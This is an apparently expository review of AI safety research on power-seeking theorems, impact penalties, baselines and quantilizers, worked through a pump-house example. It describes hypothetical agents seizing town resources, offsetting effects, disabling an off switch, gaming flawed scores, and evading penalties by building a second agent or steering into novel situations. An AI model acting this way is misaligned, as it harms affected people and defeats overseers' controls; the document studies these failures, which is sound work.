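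We learn little about local goals from this. The five fluents in the pump house have 24 possible combinations, once we exclude those with a low river and a running mill. The tank is full in 12 of them, so the goal "the tank is full" gives those 12 states a reward of 1 and the rest a reward of 0. There are 2,704,156 ways to distribute 12 ones among 24 states, and only two depend on the tank alone, one rewarding a full tank and the other an empty one. So a theorem about most rearrangements of this goal is almost entirely about goals that aren't local.

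### What the theorems don't show

The best-known use of these theorems is in arguments that AI will take power from humanity. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that they don't support this conclusion, because even if power helps with many goals, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Money is useful for nearly everything, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also value fairness and other people's welfare.

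One of Thorstad's objections to Turner and colleagues is an example called Dreamland. He replaces the single "off" state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and in which it does nothing except count sheep. Four such states are enough for the pump controller. It then has six final states, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in two-thirds of the arrangements, so most reward functions favour going there. If this is a good prediction, engineers can make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would see that the four states hardly differ, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do. Either way, the result depends on how finely somebody chose to describe being switched off, which is the same difficulty about vocabulary as in Fodor's fridgeon example.

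Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent by rearranging its rewards. Somebody who helps an old lady across the street could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favour one of the crimes, but this is no reason to expect a crime. Whether to expect one depends on how the person came to have their values. For an AI system, the equivalent is its design and training, which the theorems leave out.

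Thorstad is less critical of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's central claim, that an agent indifferent to people will strip their region of resources, which he calls "plausible, but not especially novel". He questions why anyone should expect that indifference. In the Bit Universe, the weights come from outside, presumably from the designers, who could give people's region a high weight. They could also make the agent risk-averse, or have it multiply each act's value by the probability that people would judge the act not catastrophic.

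The indifference comes from the designer, who makes the criterion local by giving everything outside the tank a weight of zero. The objection is therefore a good reason not to give an agent such a criterion, but it doesn't make the criterion safer. All of these remedies except risk aversion give up locality, since they require the agent to evaluate the town or predict what people would think of a dam. Risk aversion alone wouldn't help here, because plan C is the least risky way to fill the tank.

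A system may also have values that nobody put into its instructions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios assume a single optimizer with one overriding goal, whereas a language model gets most of its values from the human writing it learned from. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It rejected the plan on moral grounds. Such a system may not be indifferent to the town, in the theorems' sense, even if its instructions mention only the tank. But this is one model's answer, which is weaker evidence than what an agent does when a forbidden plan would work better.

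### Wanting milk, and wanting anything at all

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what is rational to pursue, which people often confuse. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to get it because the attempt would take years and probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or develop new technology, since this would only delay the milk.

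This bounded goal does discourage gathering resources, which is consistent with Theorem 2. Resources that arrive too late don't raise the score, so the condition that U(b) be greater than u isn't met. But the goal doesn't discourage *fast* ways of using the outside world. For example, an agent scored only on speed has a reason to drive through red lights. The goal in the pump house has a deadline but no reward for finishing early, so the agent can spend the whole morning gathering resources without lowering its score.

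Gallow then asks what an agent would probably choose if its desires were selected at random from all possible desires. Gallow finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards having more choices later, but none towards survival or acquiring resources as such. This undercuts the argument that a machine with unknown goals would seize resources by default. It doesn't contradict a theorem about indifferent agents, because random desires almost always include some preference for or against the mill, the cellar and the town, while a local goal includes none.

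Two other objections matter less for the pump house. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality (choosing good means to one's ends) doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, but the proof of Theorem 2 never assumes that the agent defends its goal against change. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For an optimizer that ranks plans by expected score, a resource promotes the goal if it raises the highest expected score the optimizer can reach.

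### Power for an agent with one local goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to identify what is right in the convergence thesis using fewer assumptions. In the model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximizes the expected score of the final outcome. There are no regions and no rewards at each step. Each strategy yields a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to every outcome, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

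If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, no agent expects to do worse in it. If the extra lotteries widen the range in every direction, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others expects to do strictly better, because it can take the lottery that was best before and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This second result holds for each goal separately, including local ones, without assuming that goals are random.

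Tarsney admits that real choices rarely meet the condition, because most of them close off some options while opening others. The paper also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. For example, there might be five possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other four equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/7, leaving 1/7 for each of the others.

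| Agent | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Only one outcome is good | 1/4 | 3/7 |
| Only one outcome is bad | 1 | 6/7 |

The numbers are the highest probability of a good outcome that each agent can reach. The hard-to-please agent prefers the second position, and the easy-to-please agent prefers the first. To say which position is more powerful in a way that predicts an agent's choice, one has to know which agent it is.

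With a known local goal, this difficulty disappears. Only the probability of a full tank matters, so one can rank any two positions by the highest probability the agent can reach from each. Options the agent closes off elsewhere don't count as losses. A person might turn down control of the town's power station because it would leave no time for a private life, but the agent in the pump house has no such reason to refuse. A local goal therefore strengthens the case that an agent will take useful resources, because the agent lacks the competing values that Thorstad's bank robber has.

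The ceiling on the score works in the opposite direction. Tarsney notes that even near-absolute power may not tempt an agent that already expects a very good outcome without it, or for which seeking power has serious drawbacks. Suppose an attempt to take the town's electricity fails with probability p, and failure leaves the tank empty. Plan C then has an expected score of (1 − p) × 0.9999, which is higher than the sluice's only if p is below about 0.0099. If a guard stops the agent one time in fifty, opening the sluice has the higher expected score, so the agent does that instead, and the mill still stops.

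A 2 percent chance of failure would hardly deter an agent that makes paperclips without limit, because it could gain a whole town's resources. The agent with the tank is much easier to deter, but only while its chance of failure stays above 1 percent. An agent with a better model of the town can look for an hour when the guard is away. If that lowers the risk to 0.1 percent, plan C scores about 0.9989, and the agent takes the power again.

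## Penalizing change against a baseline, 2012 to 2019

An order to change nothing outside the pump house can rule out even the hand pump. An impact penalty lowers the agent's score for changes instead of forbidding them, so the agent can still make necessary changes but has a reason to prefer plans that change less.

Penalizing all change might also spare the designer from listing what to protect, a list that tends to grow with the agent's abilities. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the example of an AI that must filter spam from one email account. If it were powerful enough, it could do this by shutting down the internet. A designer who forbids killing must also think to forbid imprisonment, and then the loss of happiness or liberty. Arbital's *Low impact* adds that such a list fails when the agent gains the power to affect something new, whereas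 "change as little as possible" would cover the new thing automatically.

### A world without the agent

To penalize change, the designer needs a *baseline* to compare the world with. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed one in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012). A "master" AI's only action is to write the source code of a "disciple" AI that will do the work. The code travels down a wire, where a random event X has a small chance of erasing it. The disciple runs if the code arrives (X = 1) and never exists if the code is erased (X = 0). The master predicts the future in both cases, and the difference between the two predictions is the disciple's impact.

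Because of the random event, it is physically possible that the disciple never exists, and the master can predict what would happen then as it would for any other possibility. In Armstrong's example, the master values only the first thousand paperclips. It should then write a disciple that makes about a thousand paperclips in an open factory and leaves the rest of the world alone.

Armstrong and Levinstein later dropped the second AI and wrote the agent's score as:

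U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task, R is the impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. R is defined by comparing the world where the AI starts up with the world where the starting signal fails.

In the pump house, let u be p, the probability of a full tank, and let R be n, the number of outside fluents a plan changes. The hand pump changes none, the sluice changes two and the dam changes all four.

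| Plan | Score | μ = 0.001 | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hand pump | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.95** |
| B: sluice | 0.99 − 2μ | 0.988 | **0.97** | 0.93 |
| C: dam and town power | 0.9999 − 4μ | **0.9959** | 0.9599 | 0.8799 |

Going from the sluice to the dam gains 0.0099 and adds 2μ to the penalty, so the agent chooses the dam when μ is below 0.00495. Going from the hand pump to the sluice gains 0.04 and also adds 2μ, so the agent chooses the sluice when μ is between 0.00495 and 0.02, and pumps by hand when μ is above 0.02. The designer had to think of the mill and the town's power to give each a separate bonus, but a single μ covers both and also the cellar, as long as the cellar is among the fluents that n counts.

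Armstrong and Levinstein required u to have a maximum that is fairly easy to approach. Suppose u lies between 0 and 1, and doing nothing has no impact. A plan with impact R then scores at most 1 − μR, so the agent never picks a plan whose impact is above 1/μ. If the hand pump is available, a better plan can gain at most 0.05 over it, and the limit falls to 0.05/μ. Without a maximum there is no such limit, because enough paperclips can outweigh the penalty for any impact.

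R has no maximum in their scheme, which creates another risk. Arbital describes a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties.

A count also treats every change as equally bad. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The AI will choose the reaction that produces the least waste for its output, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction gives off only oxygen. Raising the penalty weight μ doesn't help, because the AI never switches to the harmless reaction and eventually shuts the plant down.

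### Every action changes something

The hand pump has zero impact only because the pump house has just four outside fluents. In the real world, as Arbital points out, a twitch of the thumb sends out gravitational ripples that will slightly move atoms on the other side of the galaxy. Weather magnifies small disturbances into large ones. If R counts every difference, however small, every action has practically the same enormous impact.

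This can remove every useful value of μ. Suppose any action at all changes a million fluents, on top of those already counted, and doing nothing scores 0:

- The hand pump scores 0.95 − 1,000,000μ.
- The sluice scores 0.99 − 1,000,002μ.
- The dam scores 0.9999 − 1,000,004μ.

The hand pump still scores higher than the sluice only if μ is above 0.02, but at that value the penalty for any action is at least 20,000, so the agent does nothing. As the designer lowers μ, the agent stays idle until μ is just under one millionth and then builds the dam, so no value of μ makes it pump by hand.

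Armstrong and Levinstein warned about tuning for this reason. A designer might lower μ a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next reduction might skip the safe range, if there is one. Arbital adds that tests may not reveal the problem. A weak agent's model of the world might contain only a few causal links, so that most of its actions seem to leave most things unchanged. The penalty would then work during training and fail once the agent learned enough physics to see that everything affects everything.

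R must therefore ignore some differences. Armstrong's solution was to compare predictions instead of actual events. Suppose a hurricane hits a certain coast in 10 percent of years. Using the hand pump will alter the weather, but the agent can't tell how, so it predicts 10 percent whether or not it pumps, and the difference is zero. If it deliberately steered a hurricane to the coast, its prediction would rise to nearly 100 percent, and the difference would be about 0.9. The agent must estimate each probability first and then subtract. If it estimated the size of the difference directly, it would get a large number, because it knows that its pumping will move some hurricane somewhere.

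This also deals with a loophole that Arbital calls permissiveness inside chaotic systems. If an agent has already disturbed all the air in the atmosphere, and the penalty is the same whether or not it steers hurricanes, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid steering them. When the penalty is based on predictions, it is far larger for a deliberate hurricane.

But an agent might then cause harm as long as it doesn't know who will be harmed. An Arbital article discusses whether it could release a poison under that condition. The answer depends on which predictions R compares. If the poison will kill one unknown person in a population of a million, each person's risk of death rises by only 0.000001, while the expected number of deaths rises by one. A penalty based on the largest change in any one person's risk would therefore miss the poisoning unless it also included the change in expected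 total deaths.

Lindner and colleagues note that an agent with a powerful physics engine foresees more consequences of ordinary actions, all of which count towards the penalty, so it is pushed harder towards doing nothing. Limiting its foresight is a poor remedy, because the agent needs foresight to avoid side effects.

### The argument over cancelling disturbances

In the comments on Armstrong's 2012 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a penalty on differences would lead an AI to exert more power. He argued that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the disturbances it had caused and force the world back onto the path the world would otherwise have taken.

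Paul Christiano replied that the AI can always do nothing. If its task score can't exceed 1, it won't choose a plan with a penalty above 1, so the designer only has to make sure that massive nanotechnology is penalized by more than that. This is the 1/μ limit again, and it depends on doing nothing having a small penalty. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, since even an idle computer gives off radiation that disturbs the world outside. Christiano thought such disturbances were too unpredictable to shift the AI's predictions. He compared predicting a hurricane to predicting whether an odd number of a million events will happen. If even one of the events is a fair coin toss, learning the outcome of another leaves the probability of an odd number at 50 percent.

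Christiano seems to be right about chaos, but a commenter called wedrifid then gave an example that doesn't depend on it. Researchers ask an AI whether a certain program ever halts, and the true answer is yes. That answer amounts to a proof of a theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. The AI can foresee all this, and refusing to answer might reveal even more. It therefore has a large predictable impact whatever it does, which gives it a reason to cancel that impact.

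Christiano's version avoided this by penalizing only effects outside the AI's box during the next hour. The researchers would destroy everything in the box except the answer, which they would read after the hour ended. Yudkowsky replied that the safety came from the time limit and the destroyed computer, and that the impact measure contributed nothing. Christiano thought the measure did help keep the AI in its box for that hour, but he doubted that anyone could extend the idea to more useful tasks.

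### What the penalty compares

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed several ways to define R. They called one of them "twenty billion questions". The designer chooses a huge and varied set of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same measurements count as the same. If V_w is the full list of values in world w, and ¬X now means that the AI didn't start:

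R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

A very powerful AI could take over the world and still keep all these measurements at their baseline values. The penalty is supposed to stop the AI before it becomes that powerful, because it would have to change some of the measurements along the way.

As written, though, the formula becomes weaker as the list grows. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no measurements, each 50–50 without the AI, and the AI fixes half of them. Each full list of values had a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The lists that match the AI's choices now have a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so R is about 10⁻¹⁵, although the AI controls half the measurements. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the formula could work. Comparing the measurements one at a time is an obvious choice, since the probability of each fixed value then rises from 0.5 to 1.

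A second definition uses many different goals instead of measurements. The AI's impact is low if learning that it was on would barely change the expected score for any of these goals. In the pump house, a stopped mill would change the expected score for the miller's goals even if nobody had listed the mill as a fluent, but somebody still has to choose which goals to include.

Armstrong had suggested a third definition in *Reduced impact AI* (2013). If a vastly capable investigator examined the whole solar system fifty years later and found no evidence that the AI had ever run, its impact must have been small. The AI estimates what such an investigator would conclude and tries to leave no evidence. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, the investigator gets the data bit by bit until one hypothesis (that the AI ran, or that it didn't) is ten times better supported than the other. The more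 data they need, the lower the impact and the smaller the penalty.

A reader objected that the AI could act without restraint for 49 years and spend the last year restoring everything. This seems far harder than behaving well, because the AI would have to recreate the art and engineering of those 49 years, give people false memories and overtake the light that had already left Earth. The designer could also have the investigator check a longer period instead of a single moment. The incentive is still perverse, since the AI would score as well for hiding damage as for not causing it.

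A fourth option is to compare only the general shape of the two predictions, such as how widely the possible futures spread out, rather than individual facts. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a future devoted entirely to the AI's goal might happen to have the right shape.

### Charging for the benefits

Suppose people want the tank full at noon because it supplies a hospital in the afternoon. The hospital would have no water without the agent, so the penalty counts the hospital's having water as a change to the outside world. Once the agent has its score for noon, it can lower the penalty by shutting the hospital's valve.

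Arbital describes the same problem at a larger scale. In one example, an AI told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible predicts that fewer people will die each year, so it kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was. An AI that paints cars pink might obscure people's vision so that nobody notices. Cancelling the effects of one's own actions like this became known as *offsetting*. Arbital also warns that the AI might edit its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done without it, or spread across galaxies to keep everything on its original course.

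Exempting everything that follows from the completed task would allow too much. If the pink paint consists of self-replicating machines, their spread also follows from the cars being painted. A patient enjoying good health differs from a cure that destroys the biosphere because people like the first and not the second, but the penalty was meant to avoid having to specify what people like. For an ordinary task, the operators might still be able to list the few consequences they want. If they can't, Arbital suggests that a good impact measure could at least identify a plan's largest effects for them to review.

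Armstrong and Levinstein let wanted effects through by changing the comparison. In one scheme, the AI may affect the future for free through a single output message O, and both predictions assume the same message:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

In a 2013 post, Armstrong imagines an AI that works out where to aim a laser at an approaching comet. In the baseline world without the AI, random fluctuations in a gas happen to type the same coordinates. The comet is destroyed in both worlds, so the AI incurs no penalty for saving the Earth, but it would still incur a large one for escaping from the laboratory. The scheme doesn't make the message containing the coordinates safe.

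They also suggested assuming a result instead of a message. For example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and its users later announce whether that stock did best. A random choice would have succeeded one time in a thousand. The penalty compares the AI's world with one where a random choice did succeed, so the AI can make success far more likely but is penalized for anything unusual about how it happens.

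This would solve the problem with the hospital. If both predictions assume a full tank at noon, the hospital has water in both, and the agent gains nothing by shutting the valve. But the result depends on how tanks usually get filled without the agent. If rain fills them, stopping the mill counts as a change. If the miller usually fills them by opening the sluice, the mill is normally stopped when the tank is full, so the agent can open the sluice without penalty. Using the hand pump would even incur a penalty, because the mill would then be running when it normally wouldn't be.

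Another proposal splits the work between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice finds the horizontal coordinate for a laser aimed at an asteroid, and Bob finds the vertical one. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. Both are actually on, so the laser hits. This works only while neither can see the other. If they are robots and they meet, each has to explain away the evidence that the other is running, and Armstrong and Levinstein consider their behaviour undefined.

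The same arithmetic can hide a large impact. Arbital describes two AIs that share a task, each of which would take over if the other stopped. Each compares the world with what would happen if it did nothing. Because the other AI would then do nearly the same work, each calculates its own impact as close to zero. An agent might even build such a backup to lower its later penalties.

### Three baselines

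Machine-learning researchers needed a baseline that they could compute for an agent acting in many small steps. They tried three:

| Baseline | What the present is compared with | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the agent's first action | Blocks natural change and other agents |
| Inaction | The present, had the agent never acted | Undoes the goal's own benefits |
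| Stepwise inaction | The present, had the agent skipped its latest action | Misses delayed effects |

Amodei and colleagues described the starting-state baseline in 2016 as "very naive", because an agent penalized for any difference from the start will resist every source of change. If a drought stops the mill, the agent in the pump house gains 2μ by refilling the river and restarting the wheel. If the miller stops the wheel for repairs, the agent gains by restarting it. This behaviour is called *interference*. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rule had the same weakness.

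Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the future under the agent's plan with the future under a very passive plan. The drought happens in both futures, so the agent is not penalized for it. This method is close to Armstrong's comparison with a world that lacks the agent, and it has the same problem with offsetting.

The stepwise baseline, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, removes the reason for offsetting. It compares each action the agent takes with doing nothing at that step. Once the hospital has water, doing nothing would leave it with water, so shutting the valve no longer lowers the penalty.

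Past damage also becomes part of the baseline. Suppose the agent opens the sluice at nine and the tank is full by ten. The penalty for opening it is 2μ, for the river and the mill. After that, doing nothing would leave the river low, so the agent gets no further penalty however long the mill stands still. Closing the sluice would return the river and the mill to normal, but that is also a change from doing nothing, so the agent would be penalized another 2μ for repairing the damage. A penalty that counts only losses would remove the second 2μ, but the agent would still have no reason to close the sluice.

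### Vases and sushi on a conveyor belt

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built two small grid worlds to test whether penalties cause interference or offsetting. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and is supposed to leave the sushi alone. In the other, the belt carries a vase that will break when it falls off the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the 20-step episode leaves it time to put the vase back. An agent with no penalty does fairly well in both worlds, so the tests show the harm a penalty can add.

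The first version of the tests, which the Future of Life Institute summarized, compared complete penalties. An agent with a low-impact penalty rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. An agent that had to keep its actions reversible took the sushi, for which it got no reward. But these penalties differed in both their baselines and their *deviation measures*, the rules that turn a difference into a number. A 2019 revision therefore tried every combination of the three baselines with three deviation measures. These measures were based on which states the agent could still reach or how well it could pursue other goals.

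Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored behaviour on a scale that the agent couldn't see, where 1 was the best behaviour and 0 was the failure that the test looked for. These are the results for one of the measures, *relative reachability*, in the version that also charges for making states slower to reach:

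| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 (takes the sushi) | good |
| Inaction | close to 1 | 0 (puts the vase back) |
| Stepwise inaction | close to 1 | good |

The failures depend largely on the baseline, though the choice of measure sometimes hid them. A penalty for only irreversible losses did not penalize taking the vase off the belt, so the agent had nothing to offset. A measure based only on whether the agent could get back to the starting state passed the sushi test, but *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* (2019) explains that it did so "arguably, for the wrong reason". The belt never returns to its starting position, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no influence on the agent, a small-scale case of Arbital's maxed-out penalty.

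Krakovna and colleagues tried eight sizes of penalty, from 0.1 to 300, and reported the one with the best hidden score. The zeros are therefore strong evidence, because none of the eight prevented the failure. In the vase test, once the agent has collected its 50 points, it can gain only by reducing the penalty, so even a tiny penalty makes it worth putting the vase back. The good scores are weaker evidence, because a real designer has no hidden score to tune against and the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

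In another world, the agent could disable an off switch that would end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses of ability disabled the switch, while agents also penalized for gains left it alone. However, penalizing gains also discourages improvements that people want.

### Delayed effects and second agents

The belt tests favour the stepwise baseline, but they contain no effects that arrive late. For example, the dam may flood the cellar only after a week, and by then the cellar would flood even if the agent did nothing more. The stepwise penalty for the dam therefore leaves out the cellar and is 3μ instead of 4μ. The agent builds the dam whenever μ is below 0.0099, twice the old threshold.

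The usual fix is a *rollout*. After each action, the agent simulates two futures, one with the action and one without it, and does nothing further in either. The flooded cellar appears only in the first future, so the agent receives the penalty for the flood when it builds the dam.

However, the agent is penalized at that moment whether or not the damage ever happens. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that goes shopping and leaves the front door open, so the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, so it has no reason to close it. Here people want the agent to offset the effect of its action. They suggest using causes to distinguish this case from that of a rescued vase, since opening the door was a means of getting to the shop, while the vase's rescue is a consequence of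 completing the task. An agent with a causal model could leave the consequences of its goal alone and offset its other effects. Lindner and colleagues could see how to do this for tasks with a definite goal state, but not for tasks in which the agent earns rewards along the way.

Another repair keeps the inaction baseline but rewards the agent for as long as the task stays done, so the agent loses reward if it puts the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that this also gives the agent a reason to avoid being shut down, since it earns no reward once it is switched off. In the pump house, this repair would replace the noon deadline with a reward for keeping the tank full all afternoon.

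In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong showed that an agent can get around the stepwise baseline by building a second agent and then doing nothing. The first agent's behaviour then matches the baseline exactly, so its penalty is zero at every later step, while the second agent pursues the goal without restriction. The inaction baseline is harder to evade this way if R compares a long list of facts about the world, because a stopped mill then counts no matter which agent stopped it.

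Victoria Krakovna replied that rollouts would penalize the agent when it built its helper, provided that the measure included something the helper was going to do. Armstrong answered that this penalty would also have to be higher than the penalty for useful, safe work. Otherwise, a designer who sets μ low enough for the agent to do its job also sets it too low to deter the agent from building the helper.

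All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that can't simply stop while carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car is no loss, so the agent isn't penalized for it. The designer could instead use a known safe way of driving as the baseline, but would then have to work out a safe baseline for each task.

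## Limiting how hard or how long the agent optimizes, from 2013

A waterworks employee told to fill the tank by noon won't build a dam, partly because most people stop looking for a better plan once they have a decent one. Impact penalties are meant to produce the same restraint by changing the agent's score. Some researchers have instead left the score alone and limited how thoroughly the agent searches or how far ahead it looks.

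### Accepting any plan that is good enough

*Satisficing*, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that AI systems could do this instead of maximizing.

In the pump house, a threshold of 0.95 permits all three plans, 0.98 excludes the hand pump, and 0.995 leaves only the dam. The designer therefore has to know how well the safest plan performs and set the threshold no higher than that. Even then, the result depends on which plan the agent considers first. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes a clever system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a probability of 99.9 percent. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which could easily meet that requirement. Bostrom acknowledged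 this flaw.

A satisficer might also build a maximizer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this an obvious objection, since maximizing can be a very effective way to satisfice. The agent in the pump house could write a second program that maximizes the chance of a full tank and hand over the controls. If the second program succeeds as often as the dam does, this plan passes any threshold that the dam passes.

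### Quantilizers

The announcement introduced Jessica Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*. The designer supplies a *base distribution*, which gives each plan a probability, such as how likely a person would be to choose it. The agent then does three things:

1. It ranks the plans by expected score.
2. It keeps the highest-ranked plans that together make up a share q of the base distribution.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

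With q = 0.01, the agent picks from the top 1 percent. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes an optimizer over the plans the base distribution includes.

Suppose the waterworks staff would use the hand pump 90 percent of the time, open the sluice 9.9 percent of the time and build the dam 0.1 percent of the time:

| q | Hand pump | Sluice | Dam | Chance of a full tank |
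|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.954 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 0.958 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.991 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.9999 |

For q = 0.01, the top 1 percent consists of the dam's entire 0.1 percent and 0.9 percentage points of the sluice's share, so the agent builds the dam one time in ten.

Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do. Let D(a) be the base probability of plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Keeping a share q and scaling it up to 100 percent multiplies each probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that the designer left out of the score, as long as it is never negative. The expected cost is then:

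Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = (expected cost under the base distribution)/q

If the dam has a cost of 1 and the other plans have a cost of 0, the expected cost under the base distribution is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the bound is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The quantilizer's expected cost equals this bound because the dam has the highest score.

The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm might be. It covers the cellar, the town's power and anything else, including what nobody would think to put on a list of protected fluents. It also covers building a maximizer: if the staff would build one one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000.

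### When the bound is useless

The bound offers little protection against damage that people often do. Suppose stopping the mill has a cost of 1. The staff stop it 10 percent of the time, counting both the sluice and the dam, so with q = 0.1 the bound on expected cost is 0.1/0.1 = 1. This allows the agent to stop the mill every time, and the table shows that it does. If the worst possible cost is 1, the bound guarantees nothing when q is no larger than the expected cost under the base distribution.

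The proof also fails if the score can leave out benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of the staff's plans do 1,000 units of hidden harm and the other half do 1,000 units of hidden good. On average, the staff do no net harm. But if the harmful plans fill the tank slightly more reliably, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only from those, and its expected hidden harm is 1,000 units.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about the hidden part of a plan's value:

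- If hidden harm has no limit but hidden benefit does, quantilizing has the best guarantee.
- If hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit doesn't, either plain optimization or plain imitation is best.
- If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

These guarantees assume that the demonstrators do little hidden harm on average. *When to use quantilization* argues that a fully general, autonomous task has no limit in either direction, because its effects could spread indefinitely. It leaves open whether any important narrower task meets the conditions.

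Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. One task was to drive a car to a finish line, but the score measured how far right the car was. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards by trial and error, parked on the right-hand hill. Another task was to make a one-legged robot walk, but the score measured how far it leaned forward, and the learner made it fall over. In the third, a pinball game, the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points, a strategy the designer didn't want.

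The quantilizers did better than these learners in all three tasks, but only the one with q = 0.01 clearly beat a system that simply imitated human players, and only in the walking task. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task in which the theory gave a guarantee. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only samples of human play and learned to imitate them imperfectly, whereas the theorem assumes an exact base distribution.

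The theorem also covers only a single choice. An agent that quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.5 can make a particular ten-step sequence 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to agents that act over many steps and shows that computing what such an agent should do is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

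### Where the base distribution comes from

Taylor and colleagues say the main problem with quantilizers is choosing a base distribution. A random plan from the distribution has to be safe, and a random plan from its top 1 percent has to solve the task.

A model trained on human behaviour is an obvious source of actions to choose from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the simplest version, which draws several outputs from such a model and returns the one with the highest score. With 100 draws, no output becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was with one. But if the model predicts very accurately, there can be little to choose from. If it is nearly certain that the staff will use the hand pump, almost all of the top-scoring 1 percent of outputs may also use the hand pump.

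Developers of language models often use a related restraint. They subtract a penalty from the model's score for departing from a base model that imitates human writing. The usual penalty, called *KL divergence*, measures the average departure, while a quantilizer limits the largest one. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that both belong to one family of penalties. If s(x) is the score of output x, and γ is the weight of the KL penalty, the best strategy is to choose x with a probability proportional to:

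D(x) × e^(s(x)/γ)

A small γ makes high-scoring outputs enormously more likely, but an output the base model would never produce still has zero probability.

Michael Cohen and other researchers argued in 2024 that this restraint can fail when the base model is a learned prediction of what people do. In a situation nobody has faced, a careful predictor can't rule much out, so it gives some probability to behaviour that nobody would choose. A capable agent can steer into such a situation and then do what serves its goal with little extra penalty. The pump house staff might never build a dam, but a model of the staff would still give some probability to their building one after an unprecedented change to the river.

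### Deadlines and the sealed room

An agent with a noon deadline has no reason to care what happens in the afternoon, but using the town's electricity can still help it fill the tank before noon. A deadline removes the motive for using the outside world only if nothing the agent does there can affect its score before the deadline.

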